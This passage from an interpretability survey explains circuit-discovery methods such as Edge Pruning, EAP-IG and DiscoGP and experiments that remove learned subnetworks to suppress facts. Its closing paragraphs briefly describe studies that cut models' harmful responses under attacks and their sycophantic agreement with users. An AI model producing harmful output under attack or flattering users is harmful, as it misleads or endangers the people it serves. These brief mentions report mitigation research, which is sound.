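The formulas give the following results for three values of log α:

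| log α | m without noise | Draws with m = 0 | Draws in between | Draws with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.957 | 0.1% | 64.4% | 35.5% |
| 3 | 1 | under 0.1% | 28.8% | 71.2% |
| −3 | 0 | 71.2% | 28.8% | under 0.1% |

The noise keeps the search from getting stuck. Once clipping has set an entry to 0 or 1, a small change in log α has no effect on it, so the gradient is zero. An edge with a log α of 3 or −3 would never change again without noise, but with it the edge still has a nonzero gradient in 29% of draws.

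After training, Bhaskar and colleagues round every entry to 0 or 1. They use the average entry as the share of edges to keep, and look for the threshold that keeps this share. The threshold usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8, so they would keep the edges with a log α of 2 and 3 and remove the edge with −3.

### Reaching a chosen sparsity

The main loss is the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the circuit. By itself it would favour keeping every edge, so Edge Pruning adds a term that pushes the current sparsity s toward a target t:

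λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

In their weight searches, Bayazit's team chose the sparsity coefficient in advance. Here the search adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ by gradient ascent as it runs. If the target sparsity is 0.90 and the current sparsity is 0.85, λ₁ rises in proportion to the gap of 0.05, which increases the pressure to cut edges until the circuit reaches the target. If sparsity exceeds the target, λ₁ falls. This is a Lagrangian method, a standard way of enforcing a constraint during optimisation.

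On GPT-2 small, the target sparsity rises steadily from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Runs tend to settle slightly below the target, so the final target can be as high as 1.1, even though sparsity cannot exceed 1. High sparsities were hard to reach with edge masks alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask entry for each writer. An edge is kept only if its own entry and its writer's entry are both 1. Switching off a single head in the first block of GPT-2 small removes 409 edges at once.

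### What Edge Pruning found

The most-used test in this field is indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing the sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Bhaskar and colleagues used a version with 30 sentence templates and, unlike earlier studies, scored circuits on examples that the search had not used. Edge Pruning's circuit at 98.8% sparsity matched the full model as closely as a circuit at 96.8% sparsity from ACDC, the next-best method. It used about 390 edges, compared with about 1,040 for ACDC (the paper reports 2.65 times fewer). The gap between the methods was much smaller on two easier tasks, IOI with a single template and the choice between "he" and "she".

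Edge Pruning also made better use of additional examples. At 96.6% sparsity on IOI, with all runs on one H100 GPU, the results were:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so the circuits from the other two methods did worse than chance. The comparison did not include EAP-IG, a stronger version of EAP that appeared at about the same time.

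To test Edge Pruning against a known answer, Bhaskar and colleagues used Tracr, which compiles a program into the weights of a transformer. They tested two programs, one that computes the share of x's among the symbols so far and one that reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly. The test is fairly easy, because ACDC also recovers these circuits when removed edges carry zeros, as they did here. For the list-reversing program, Edge Pruning also needed special settings and twice as many training steps as for GPT-2.

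The largest experiment used CodeLlama-13B on expressions such as "(True and False) or (False and True)". The researchers searched for one circuit with a written instruction in the prompt and another with three solved examples:

| Edges kept | Number | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Circuit for the instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
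| Circuit for the examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit holds less than 0.04% of the edges and comes within three points of the full model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. The match is slightly less close than the accuracy figures imply, because the instruction circuit gives a different answer from the full model on 10% of prompts. The circuits share 653 edges, more than 1,700 times as many as expected by chance, which suggests that the model handles both kinds of prompt partly through the same connections. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs. A circuit of a thousand edges is still very hard to interpret, and Bhaskar and colleagues worked out a plausible role for only two connected heads.

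Edge masks can also show that a model solves parts of a task separately. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 2.4 million parameters on several number sequences cut into labelled pieces and shuffled together. When a label signalled that an earlier sequence was resuming, the model had to continue it. Edge Pruning found completely distinct circuits for the first and second predictions after the label. Separate experiments supported this finding. The first prediction depended on the label, but the second largely did not, as by then the model could identify the sequence from the number before it.

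A circuit that reproduces the model's output might still compute it differently. Bhaskar and colleagues checked for this by removing each of a circuit's edges from the circuit and, separately, from the full model. Edges that mattered to the full model always mattered to the circuit. Some edges mattered only to the circuit, probably because the full model has backups that the circuit lacks.

### Scoring edges and then cutting

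The main alternatives to a learned mask estimate the importance of each edge and discard the least important ones. ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, does this one edge at a time. It starts with the full graph H and works backward from the output. For each edge e, Conmy and colleagues compute

KL(model ‖ H without e) − KL(model ‖ H).

If the difference is below a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge and moves on to the next one. When the task was to complete the sentence about the war with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already identified all 68 by hand.

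Because ACDC tests each edge with earlier cuts in place, it can handle simple backups. If two edges can do the same job, the search removes one without harm and keeps the other, because removing both would do damage. However, the result can depend on the order of the tests, and many cuts whose effects each fall just below the threshold can add up to serious damage. ACDC also needs a forward pass (a full run of the model) for every edge.

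Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the edge from u to v as

(ỹᵤ − yᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v),

where L is a loss such as the score of the wrong name minus the score of the right one. The formula multiplies the change in the writer's output by the rate at which the loss responds to the reader's input. One run on the original text, one on the corrupted text and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give the scores of all edges at once. The search then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

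The estimate is rough. In a small model that completes Python documentation, it explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and made them look about twice as large as they were. Even so, Syed and colleagues recovered known circuits better with EAP than with ACDC on two of three tasks. EAP can't use the KL divergence from the original model as its loss, because that divergence is at its minimum on the original text, so its gradient and every score would be zero.

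Hanna and colleagues address this problem with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the two texts' token embeddings in m steps, from fully corrupted to fully original, and averages the gradient over the steps:

(ỹᵤ − yᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(blend k)/∂(input of v).

With m = 5, the circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP across six tasks on GPT-2 small. Circuits based on the exact effect of corrupting each edge were sometimes more faithful than those from EAP-IG.

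In June 2026, Wu, Tonin and Cevher, in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), proposed a further correction called CEAP, where the C stands for conductance. EAP-IG gives every step equal weight, even if the activation a on an edge hardly moves in one step and jumps in the next. CEAP multiplies the gradient in each step by the distance that the activation travels in that step:

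Σₖ (∂M/∂a at step k) · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ),

where M is the measure of performance. For an activation with many components, CEAP adds up their scores.

A toy example shows how the three formulas differ. Suppose M equals a when a is below 1, and equals 1 otherwise. On the original text a is 2, and on the corrupted text it is 0, so corrupting the edge lowers M by 1. EAP uses only the gradient at a = 2, which is zero, so it scores the edge 0. Suppose also that a = 2x² when the blend contains a share x of the original text. The gradient is then 1 for the first 71% of the path and 0 afterwards. With many small steps, EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 0.71 by the total change in a of 2 and gets 1.41, while CEAP gets the correct answer of 1.

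Wu and colleagues prove that when a model's output is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches by the true effect of corrupting them, while integrated gradients may not. In practice, CEAP's circuits are about as faithful as EAP-IG's and vary as much or less between samples of the same data.

The methods differ greatly in cost:

| Method | Passes through the model |
|---|---|
| ACDC | one forward pass per edge, about 32,000 for GPT-2 small |
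| EAP | two forward and one backward |
| EAP-IG | roughly m times as many as EAP |
| CEAP | about the same as EAP-IG |
| Edge Pruning | about 3,000 training steps, each with forward and backward passes |

The first four rows are per batch of examples, whereas the 3,000 steps of Edge Pruning are a total. This is why EAP was over a hundred times faster than Edge Pruning on 200 examples but four times slower on 100,000.

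EAP, EAP-IG and CEAP score each edge while all the others are intact. If two edges can substitute for each other, both can look unimportant, and the search may discard both. More accurate gradients do not fix this. Training a learned mask tests many combinations of edges, which can reveal that one of the two has to stay.

### Masking weights and edges together

DiscoGP learns a weight mask and an edge mask for the same circuit. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argue that either mask alone describes a circuit incompletely, because a weight mask leaves all the components connected, and an edge mask leaves every selected component with all its weights, including those that serve other tasks. DiscoGP uses the same random scores and straight-through estimator as the weight searches of Csordás and Bayazit, and alternates between pruning weights and pruning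 edges.

DiscoGP's loss rewards a small circuit that gives the full model's answers. It also includes the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the possible answers and the predictions of the model without the circuit, which is lowest when that model gives every answer the same probability. DiscoGP thus trains for both sufficiency and necessity, while Edge Pruning trains only for sufficiency.

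Yu and colleagues set removed elements to zero because, they argue, corrupted activations still contain information about the original text, so a circuit may seem to perform a task when it is using information from outside the circuit. When they ran well-known circuits from earlier work with zeros elsewhere, performance fell to nearly random levels. A circuit has to supply much more under zero ablation, so this result doesn't show that the earlier circuits were wrong. DiscoGP's own circuits kept near-perfect accuracy under this stricter condition. In these circuits, the attention weights were mostly in the lower layers and the edges mostly in the upper layers.

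In 2026, *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* extended DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two models that turn recorded speech into vectors. The researchers compared its circuits with the full model under a trained output layer, and with circuits from a network with random weights. These are some of the accuracies on held-out recordings:

| Task and model | Full model | Circuit | Circuit in a random network |
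|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels, HuBERT | 79.8% | 89.2% | 77.3% |
| Vowels, Wav2Vec 2.0 | 55.3% | 85.6% | 74.3% |
| Keywords, HuBERT | 97.8% | 91.4% | 79.7% |
| Fake speech, Wav2Vec 2.0 | 92.0% | 88.7% | 89.0% |

The vowel circuit in Wav2Vec 2.0 holds 3.1% of the weights and 0.6% of the edges, yet it is thirty points more accurate than the full model. The mask search must have learned part of the task itself, because a circuit that only isolated what the full model already did could hardly improve on it by that much. A mask over random weights reaches 74.3% accuracy, which shows how much a mask can learn. Pretraining still adds 11 points on this task, but none on detecting fake speech with the same model.

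Memory limits how far the method scales, because the number of edge masks grows with the square of the number of blocks. The same researchers reduced memory use by cutting some connections before the search. Moderate cuts usually lower accuracy only slightly, but on HuBERT's vowels, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 42.2% in the version that used the least memory.

### Which methods lead

Comparisons in the papers that introduce a method tend to favour it, since each paper chooses its own tasks and measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with four tasks, four language models and a hidden test set. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit as

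f = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit),

where each term is the difference in score between the right answer and the answer that the corrupted text calls for. If the full model has a difference of 4, the empty circuit −1 and the circuit 3.5, then f = 4.5 / 5 = 0.9.

The benchmark computes f for circuits ranging from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the curve with two measures. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and f = 1, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CPR can exceed 1 because removing the parts that work against the right answer can make a circuit outperform the full model. CMD is therefore better for testing whether a circuit explains the model, and CPR is better for testing whether it contains the parts that help performance.

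In the original comparison, EAP-IG performed best on average. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), a learned edge mask, came close on IOI but needed too much memory for the larger models. Testing every edge exactly did not guarantee the best circuit, giving a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples in this slow test, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of cutting many together.

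A competition later in 2025 changed the standings. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report eight new methods from three teams. One team used the scores from EAP-IG as starting values for Edge Pruning, and then averaged the result with three versions of EAP. Another team recomputed EAP-IG scores on resampled data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. The table combines results from the benchmark and the competition:

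| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
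| Average of Edge Pruning and EAP versions | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| EAP-IG with unstable edges removed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

The average that includes Edge Pruning scores best on CPR, and EAP-IG without unstable edges scores best on CMD for IOI. Many of the gaps in CMD are tiny, and the hidden test set for multiple choice has only 50 questions. Neither new method is a safe choice for every model. The averaged method was tested only on the two smallest models, and on Llama-3.1, with 8 billion parameters, removing unstable edges worsened CMD on multiple choice from 0.14 with ordinary EAP-IG to 0.45.

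The benchmark fills removed edges with corrupted activations, which favours methods that search under the same condition. The ranking differs under zero ablation, where removed edges are set to zero. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) credits DiscoGP with the best reported performance and finds that methods that optimise all edges jointly tend to beat those that score them separately. Wu and colleagues still call EAP-IG the state of the art. EAP-IG is a sensible default for a large model and a small set of examples because it needs little compute and is nearly as faithful as any other method. A learned mask is worth the extra compute when there are many varied examples, or when the circuit has to work under zero ablation.

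### Models trained to have few connections

All these methods are applied to models whose training did nothing to make their circuits sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers instead trained transformers with most weights forced to zero. They then learned a mask over small units such as individual neurons, and counted the nonzero weights between the selected units as the circuit's edges. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss, and removing the selected units severely damaged performance on the task. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had a recognisable function even when examined one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. However, Wu and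 colleagues found that these models still use different circuits for different wordings of the same task.

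## What happens when a learned subnetwork is removed?

Bayazit and colleagues ran the standard removal experiment on GPT-2, and later work on larger models has adapted their method.

### Ten groups of facts in GPT-2

Seven of the ten target groups came from WordNet. Each starts from a word such as "building" or "location" and contains 11 to 19 statements like "A chart is a map". The other three came from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and contain 36 to 40 statements about fruit, the sun and swimming, such as "A fruit can be eaten". To assemble a group, the researchers followed random links in the database from one starting word for up to three steps. They kept only facts whose last word is a single token, so that one probability measures each fact, and chose the wording on which GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity.

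The control facts came from the same two databases, excluding facts that shared an entity with a target group. For WordNet, the search used 9,751 control facts and the researchers measured the damage on 50 others. For ConceptNet, the search used 5,455 and they measured the damage on 606 others. They also split the ordinary text, a set of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2, between the search and the measurement. However, the search trained on every target fact, so the main results measure suppression on those same sentences.

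The researchers ran each search with three seeds. For every learned mask, they also removed a random subnetwork with the same sparsity in each module. The average changes in perplexity for GPT-2 small were:

| Facts | What they removed | Sparsity | ΔPPL, target facts | ΔPPL, control facts | ΔPPL, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Learned weights | 98.6% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
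| WordNet | Random weights | 98.6% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| WordNet | Learned neurons | 95.3% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| WordNet | Random neurons | 95.3% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| ConceptNet | Learned weights | 99.1% | +636.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| ConceptNet | Random weights | 99.1% | +21.0 | +14.6 | +1.5 |
| ConceptNet | Learned neurons | 94.9% | +22,422 | +71.9 | +5.4 |
| ConceptNet | Random neurons | 94.9% | +110.7 | +70.4 | +11.2 |

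The intact model's perplexity was 162.4 on the WordNet targets and 429.0 on the ConceptNet targets. Removing the learned weights raised perplexity 24 times as much as removing random weights for the WordNet targets, and 30 times as much for the ConceptNet targets. The effect varied widely between groups (from 62 to 2,217 on WordNet), but removing the learned weights had a larger average effect than removing random ones in all ten groups.

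The learned weight masks also did much less harm to control facts than the random ones. The search trained the learned masks to spare control examples, whereas the random masks were chosen without regard to them. The result shows that this protection extends to control facts outside the training set, but it is weak evidence of how important the randomly chosen weights were.

### How much of a fact disappears

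Despite the rise of 590.9, removing the learned subnetwork only partly suppressed the target facts. Bayazit and colleagues also report that the log-probability of the last word of a WordNet target fact fell by 1.1 on average, which reduced the word's probability to about a third of its original value. Removing random weights lowered the log-probability by only 0.1, which reduced the probability by about a tenth. On ConceptNet, removing the learned subnetwork left about two fifths of the original probability, while removing random weights had almost no effect.

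GPT-2 small gave the correct words a low probability even before any weights were removed. Its perplexity of 162.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.6%, and the correct word ranked about 45th among its predictions on average. This does not mean that the model lacked the facts, since many words can reasonably follow "A chart is a". Removing the learned weights lowered the correct word's rank by another 321 places, compared with 12 for random weights. The removal therefore mostly made an unlikely word less likely, and seldom took away an answer that the model would have given.

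The researchers also tested whether the result depended on the exact mask. They reasoned that if the suppression were an accident of one combination of weights, removing a few more random weights might undo it. But the target facts stayed suppressed as they enlarged the subnetwork with random weights in steps of half a percentage point. The protection of other abilities was more sensitive to changes in the mask. When they put some of the removed weights back at random, perplexity on control facts and ordinary text first rose, and returned to normal only as the model approached its original state. Putting weights back should repair a model, so the learned mask must have protected these examples partly through a precise balance of removals. The researchers describe this as slight overfitting.

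### Neurons and larger models

On WordNet, the neuron masks were less specific than the weight masks. Removing the learned neurons even harmed control facts nearly three times as much as removing random neurons, although the search had trained to protect such facts. On ConceptNet, removing learned or random neurons harmed control facts about equally. In both cases, removing the learned neurons harmed ordinary text less than removing random ones. The search apparently found neurons that matter for statements of fact in general.

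The researchers repeated the search for weights in larger versions of GPT-2, using three of the WordNet groups and two seeds. The table also shows the average for GPT-2 small on the same groups, with three seeds. Each cell gives the change in perplexity after removing the learned weights, followed by the change after removing random ones.

| Model | Parameters | Sparsity | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
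|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 117 million | 98.8% | +379 / +24 | +0.7 / +17.0 | +0.4 / +1.9 |
| Medium | 345 million | 96.4% | +256 / +32 | +2.5 / +9.2 | +0.7 / +3.0 |
| Large | 774 million | 98.2% | +5,780 / +6.8 | +3.2 / +2.9 | +0.2 / +0.8 |
| XL | 1.5 billion | 99.3% | +537 / +1.6 | +3.2 / +0.1 | 0.0 / +0.1 |

At every size, removing the learned weights still affected target facts far more than removing random weights did. The very large figure for GPT-2 Large comes mostly from one group. But the advantage on control facts disappeared. In GPT-2 XL, removing the learned weights raised control perplexity by 3.2, while removing random weights raised it by 0.1. The rise occurred in all six XL searches, so it is unlikely to be noise.

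Part of the reason may be that the rule for choosing a checkpoint gives priority to masks that raise control perplexity by no more than 5, regardless of the model. The intact GPT-2 small has a perplexity of 73.2 on the control facts, so this limit allows a rise of 7%. GPT-2 XL starts at 30.8, so the same limit allows 16%. Its actual rise was 3.2, or about 10%. This is small compared with the roughly sevenfold rise on the target facts, but larger than the negligible change the researchers describe.

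Random removal also became less harmful as the models grew. At similar sparsities, it raised target perplexity by 24 in GPT-2 small and by 1.6 in GPT-2 XL.

### Other wordings of the same facts

A mask trained on one wording of a fact might suppress that wording rather than the fact itself, so Bayazit and colleagues tested three WordNet groups on 20 other wordings. Removing the learned weights from GPT-2 small raised target perplexity by 492, 685 and 916, while control perplexity changed by +3, −33 and −7. They concluded that their findings hold for other wordings.

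Removing the subnetwork raised perplexity by an average of 698 on the new wordings, more than the average of 379 on the original sentences. But GPT-2 starts from a far higher perplexity on the new wordings, averaging 3,231, because the researchers had used the best wording of each fact for training. The rise is therefore about 22%, compared with about 225% on the original sentences. The test also had no random mask for comparison, and in GPT-2 small, applying a random mask had raised perplexity on the original WordNet sentences by 15%.

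It is hard to tell from this result whether the masks failed to generalise. GPT-2 small had a perplexity of 3,231 on the new sentences even before the removal, so it could barely complete them and there was little to suppress. A better test requires a model that answers correctly across several wordings of a prompt before the removal.

The neuron masks raised target perplexity by between 867 and 1,929 on the new wordings. Their effects on perplexity for control facts were erratic, ranging from a fall of 325 to a rise of 655.

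### Training the model after the removal

If a subnetwork holds knowledge that a model needs, removing the subnetwork should also make tasks that use that knowledge harder to learn. Bayazit and colleagues tested this with CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions. They linked 363 of the 1,221 test questions to facts in ConceptNet and learned a mask that suppressed those facts in GPT-2 small. After removing the subnetwork, they trained the remaining model on the benchmark's training questions.

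They used three kinds of training. Head tuning freezes the model and trains only a new layer that chooses an answer. LoRA also freezes the model but adds small trainable matrices to each block. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, including the removed ones, which start from zero and can grow back. The table shows the accuracy of the intact model after training on the 363 questions, and how many percentage points higher or lower the other models scored, averaged over three seeds:

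| Training | Intact model | Random weights removed | Learned weights removed | Learned neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | 37.2% | −3.2 | −14.4 | −6.6 |
| LoRA | 48.7% | −1.8 | −4.0 | +1.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 42.8% | +2.4 | −3.6 | +1.5 |

With head tuning, accuracy fell to 22.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. The drop was much smaller when training could change how the model computes its answers. With LoRA, the gap between the learned and random weight masks was 2.2 points, or eight questions out of 363. Removing neurons made no lasting difference under LoRA or full fine-tuning, so the model either kept the knowledge elsewhere or learned it again.

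Accuracy also fell on questions outside the target set. After full fine-tuning, it fell by 5.1 points on the whole test set but by only 3.6 on the 363 target questions, so it must have fallen by about 5.8 on the other 858. Those 858 questions are an imperfect control because some may depend on related facts that the researchers could not match to ConceptNet.

A better check came from dividing the 363 questions at random into two halves with no facts in common. The researchers learned a separate mask for each half and measured the effect on both. Averaged over the two masks and the three kinds of training, the changes in accuracy were:

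| Weights removed | Half the mask was learned for | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | −6.2 points | −2.7 points |
| Random | −1.9 points | −2.2 points |

On the other half, the learned masks did about as much harm as random ones, so almost all of their additional harm was on the questions they targeted. This is stronger evidence of specificity than the perplexity results, because the two halves contain the same kind of question and the search did not use accuracy. The effect was uneven, however. After full fine-tuning, accuracy on the second half rose by 0.4 points under the mask that targeted it.

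### One fact in one question format

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (June 2026), Elhelo, Globerson and Geva applied a modified version of this search to much larger models. They asked whether a model retrieves a fact from the same place however someone asks for it. A database would use the same entry to answer "What is the capital of France?" and a multiple-choice question about that capital. If a language model works the same way, removing the answer to one question should also remove the answer to the other.

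They tested five kinds of fact: the capitals of countries, the official languages of countries, the countries where landmarks stand, the headquarters of companies, and the instruments musicians play. Every fact appeared as an open question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, a question that asks for the wrong answer, and a statement to judge true or false. Some also appeared in two-step questions, such as one about the capital of the country where a landmark stands.

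The models were OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Gemma-2 with 9 and 27 billion. The researchers kept a fact only if a model answered questions about it with at least 75% accuracy in every open format and 85% in every other format. This avoids the main weakness of the GPT-2 experiment, because the models could answer correctly before the removal.

Elhelo's team learned one mask over attention heads and MLP neurons for each pair of fact and format. Masks for the same fact in different formats could not share any heads or neurons. Removing the selected heads and neurons had to lower accuracy on that pair without affecting other facts in the same format or the same fact in other formats. The selected heads and neurons also had to restore the answer when the researchers replaced the question's subject with meaningless characters and then inserted their activations from the original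 question.

For facts about official languages in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, removing the selected heads and neurons reduced accuracy on the target pair of fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format changed by at most 8%. In the restoration test, the selected parts recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the meaningless characters. All figures are averages over facts, measured on wordings not used in the search.

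The pattern was similar in the other models and datasets, but the strength of suppression varied. The researchers summarise each case with an entanglement score:

score = (share of target performance that survives + change on other facts + change in other formats) / 3,

where all three terms lie between 0 and 1 and performance means accuracy above chance. If removal eliminates 80% of target performance and changes the others by 4% and 6%, the score is (0.20 + 0.04 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.10. The last two terms cannot be negative, so an average score also gives a lower limit for the average drop on the target. The scores below are averages over three models and five datasets:

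| Question format | Average score | Target drop must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step question | 0.09 | 73% |
| Open question | 0.12 | 64% |
| Sentence with a blank | 0.13 | 61% |
| Multiple choice | 0.15 | 55% |
| Choosing the wrong answer | 0.24 | 28% |
| True or false | 0.25 | 25% |

Individual scores range from 0.03, for open questions about headquarters in OLMo-2 7B, to 0.32, for choosing the wrong instrument in Gemma-2 9B. A score of 0.32 can occur with almost no suppression, so the masks did not isolate every kind of fact equally well. The researchers tested Gemma-2 27B on capitals and official languages, with 21 facts each. Removal reduced target accuracy by 10% to 93% and changed the rest by at most 2%.

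The small changes outside the target pair count against two explanations. One is that a mask disables the machinery for a format, such as the ability to choose from a list, which would also harm other facts in that format. The other is that the mask removes a single store of the fact, which would make the fact fail in every format. The separation also does not depend on forcing the masks apart. When the researchers allowed overlap, the masks for one fact in two formats shared only 5% of their combined neurons. Random sets from the same layers shared 0.4%, so the formats have a small common core.

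Evidence from training, gathered without masks, suggests the same thing. The researchers tracked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model across 105 checkpoints. In 48% of the cases they could test, the model had learned a fact in one format but could not yet retrieve it in another, even though it could already answer many other questions in the second format.

Elhelo's team did not compare the effect of removing the learned masks with that of removing random masks of the same size. They considered the objection that a flexible search can find such subsets in any large network, and replied that they had measured the effects on new wordings and other facts. Those measurements make it unlikely that the masks fit only the training sentences, but they do not show how much harm removing an equally large random selection would do. The masks for other formats are a partial substitute for random masks,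 since removing them left the target answer largely intact, but the search had trained them to have that effect.

The suppression also weakened when the model could reason before answering. When Gemma-2 9B was asked which country a landmark is in, removing a pair's own mask reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% on direct answers, but by only 12% to 30% when the model first wrote out its reasoning. Reasoning also made the model more sensitive to the removal of masks for other formats. Removing the most harmful of these cut accuracy by 11% to 31%, compared with at most 8% for direct answers. When the model reasons, it seems to retrieve the fact in several ways, so the masks are less specific to one format than they are for direct answers.

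### Restoring what fine-tuning added

*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) examines which parts of a model carry the changes that fine-tuning makes, by copying activations rather than removing weights. The experiment runs a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same text, copies selected activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and measures how much of the fine-tuned model's improvement the base model gains. This tests whether the selected parts are sufficient to transfer the improvement, but not whether the fine-tuned model needs them.

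The main base model was Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads and 24 MLP layers. Asiaee fine-tuned it separately on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects (MMLU) and biomedical questions (PubMedQA). The score was the average log-probability of the correct answer and the end-of-text token. Asiaee ranked these 408 parts by how much each improved the score on its own, then copied the highest-ranked ones together. Five parts recovered 93% of the improvement on MMLU and 103% on PubMedQA, but 34% on GSM8K, where sixteen recovered 69%.

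The controls were random parts and the parts whose activations had changed most during fine-tuning. They had the following effects in a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuned once on PubMedQA:

| How Asiaee chose the parts | 3 parts | 5 parts | 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest individual effect | 76% | 94% | 107% |
| Random | 4% | 4% | 44% |
| Largest change in activation | −80% | −71% | −16% |

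A negative value means the base model got worse. Large changes in activation were therefore a poor guide to which parts mattered here. Random selection did badly with five parts but much better with sixteen, probably because a larger random set is likely to include some of the few parts that account for most of the improvement. The advantage over random selection thus depends heavily on how many parts the researcher selects.

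The five parts carried little biomedical or general knowledge. After fine-tuning, Pythia-410M scored 23.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. On PubMedQA it answered "yes" to 99.7% of the questions and matched the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The end-of-text token accounted for 89% of the improvement on MMLU and about 60% on PubMedQA. Asiaee concludes that the improvement on these two benchmarks reflects formatting, stopping after the answer, and the mix of answers in the training data. On GSM8K the end-of-text token accounted for only 6% of the improvement, but this was also the benchmark on which five parts recovered the least. A random control cannot detect this problem because it tests only whether the selected parts matter for the score, not what the score measures.

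Asiaee also checked the ranking on small transformers in which fine-tuning had changed three known heads. The score was the number of heads in both the selected and true sets, divided by the number in either. In the simplest version, ranking heads by their individual effects scored 0.60 on average, while ranking them by the size of their activation change scored 1.0. When Asiaee added decoy heads whose activations changed strongly but had little influence on the output, ranking by individual effects scored 0.64 and ranking by activation change scored 0.48. Neither ranking was reliable in both situations. A slower method, which added one head at a time and measured the effect of the whole set, scored 0.90 without decoys and 0.80 with them.

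Finally, the ranking showed which activations carry an improvement, but it did little to show where a small amount of training would reproduce it. Asiaee placed LoRA matrices in the blocks that contained the highest-ranked heads, and compared them with the same number of trainable parameters in random blocks. On GSM8K, the average loss on test questions was 1.31 for the chosen blocks and 1.28 for the random ones, so random placement was slightly better. On MMLU and PubMedQA, the chosen blocks did better, but by less than the variation between seeds. The comparison did not fully test the ranking, because it selected blocks by their heads even though MLP layers often ranked highest.

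### From GPT-2 to current models

The newer experiments use larger models than the GPT-2 study. These models give correct answers in several formats, so researchers can measure lost accuracy instead of a rise in an already high perplexity. Each mask also targets one fact rather than a dozen or more. Nobody has varied these conditions separately, so it is unclear how much of the better specificity of neuron masks comes from model size.

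Researchers have also used removal to study general behaviours, not only facts. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing weights with high importance scores for harmful responses sharply reduced the harmfulness of the models' answers under four kinds of attack. Removing random weights of similar magnitude from the same modules left harmfulness at its original level in every model and general abilities intact. The random results are averages over three draws.

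*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a similar control for models' tendency to agree with their users. The researchers set 1,000 selected weights to zero in models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In that model, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 84.4% on yes-or-no reading questions and from 74.2% to 73.4% on choosing the likely continuation of a text. When they zeroed 1,000 random weights of similar size and location instead, the scores were 85.0% and 74.4%.

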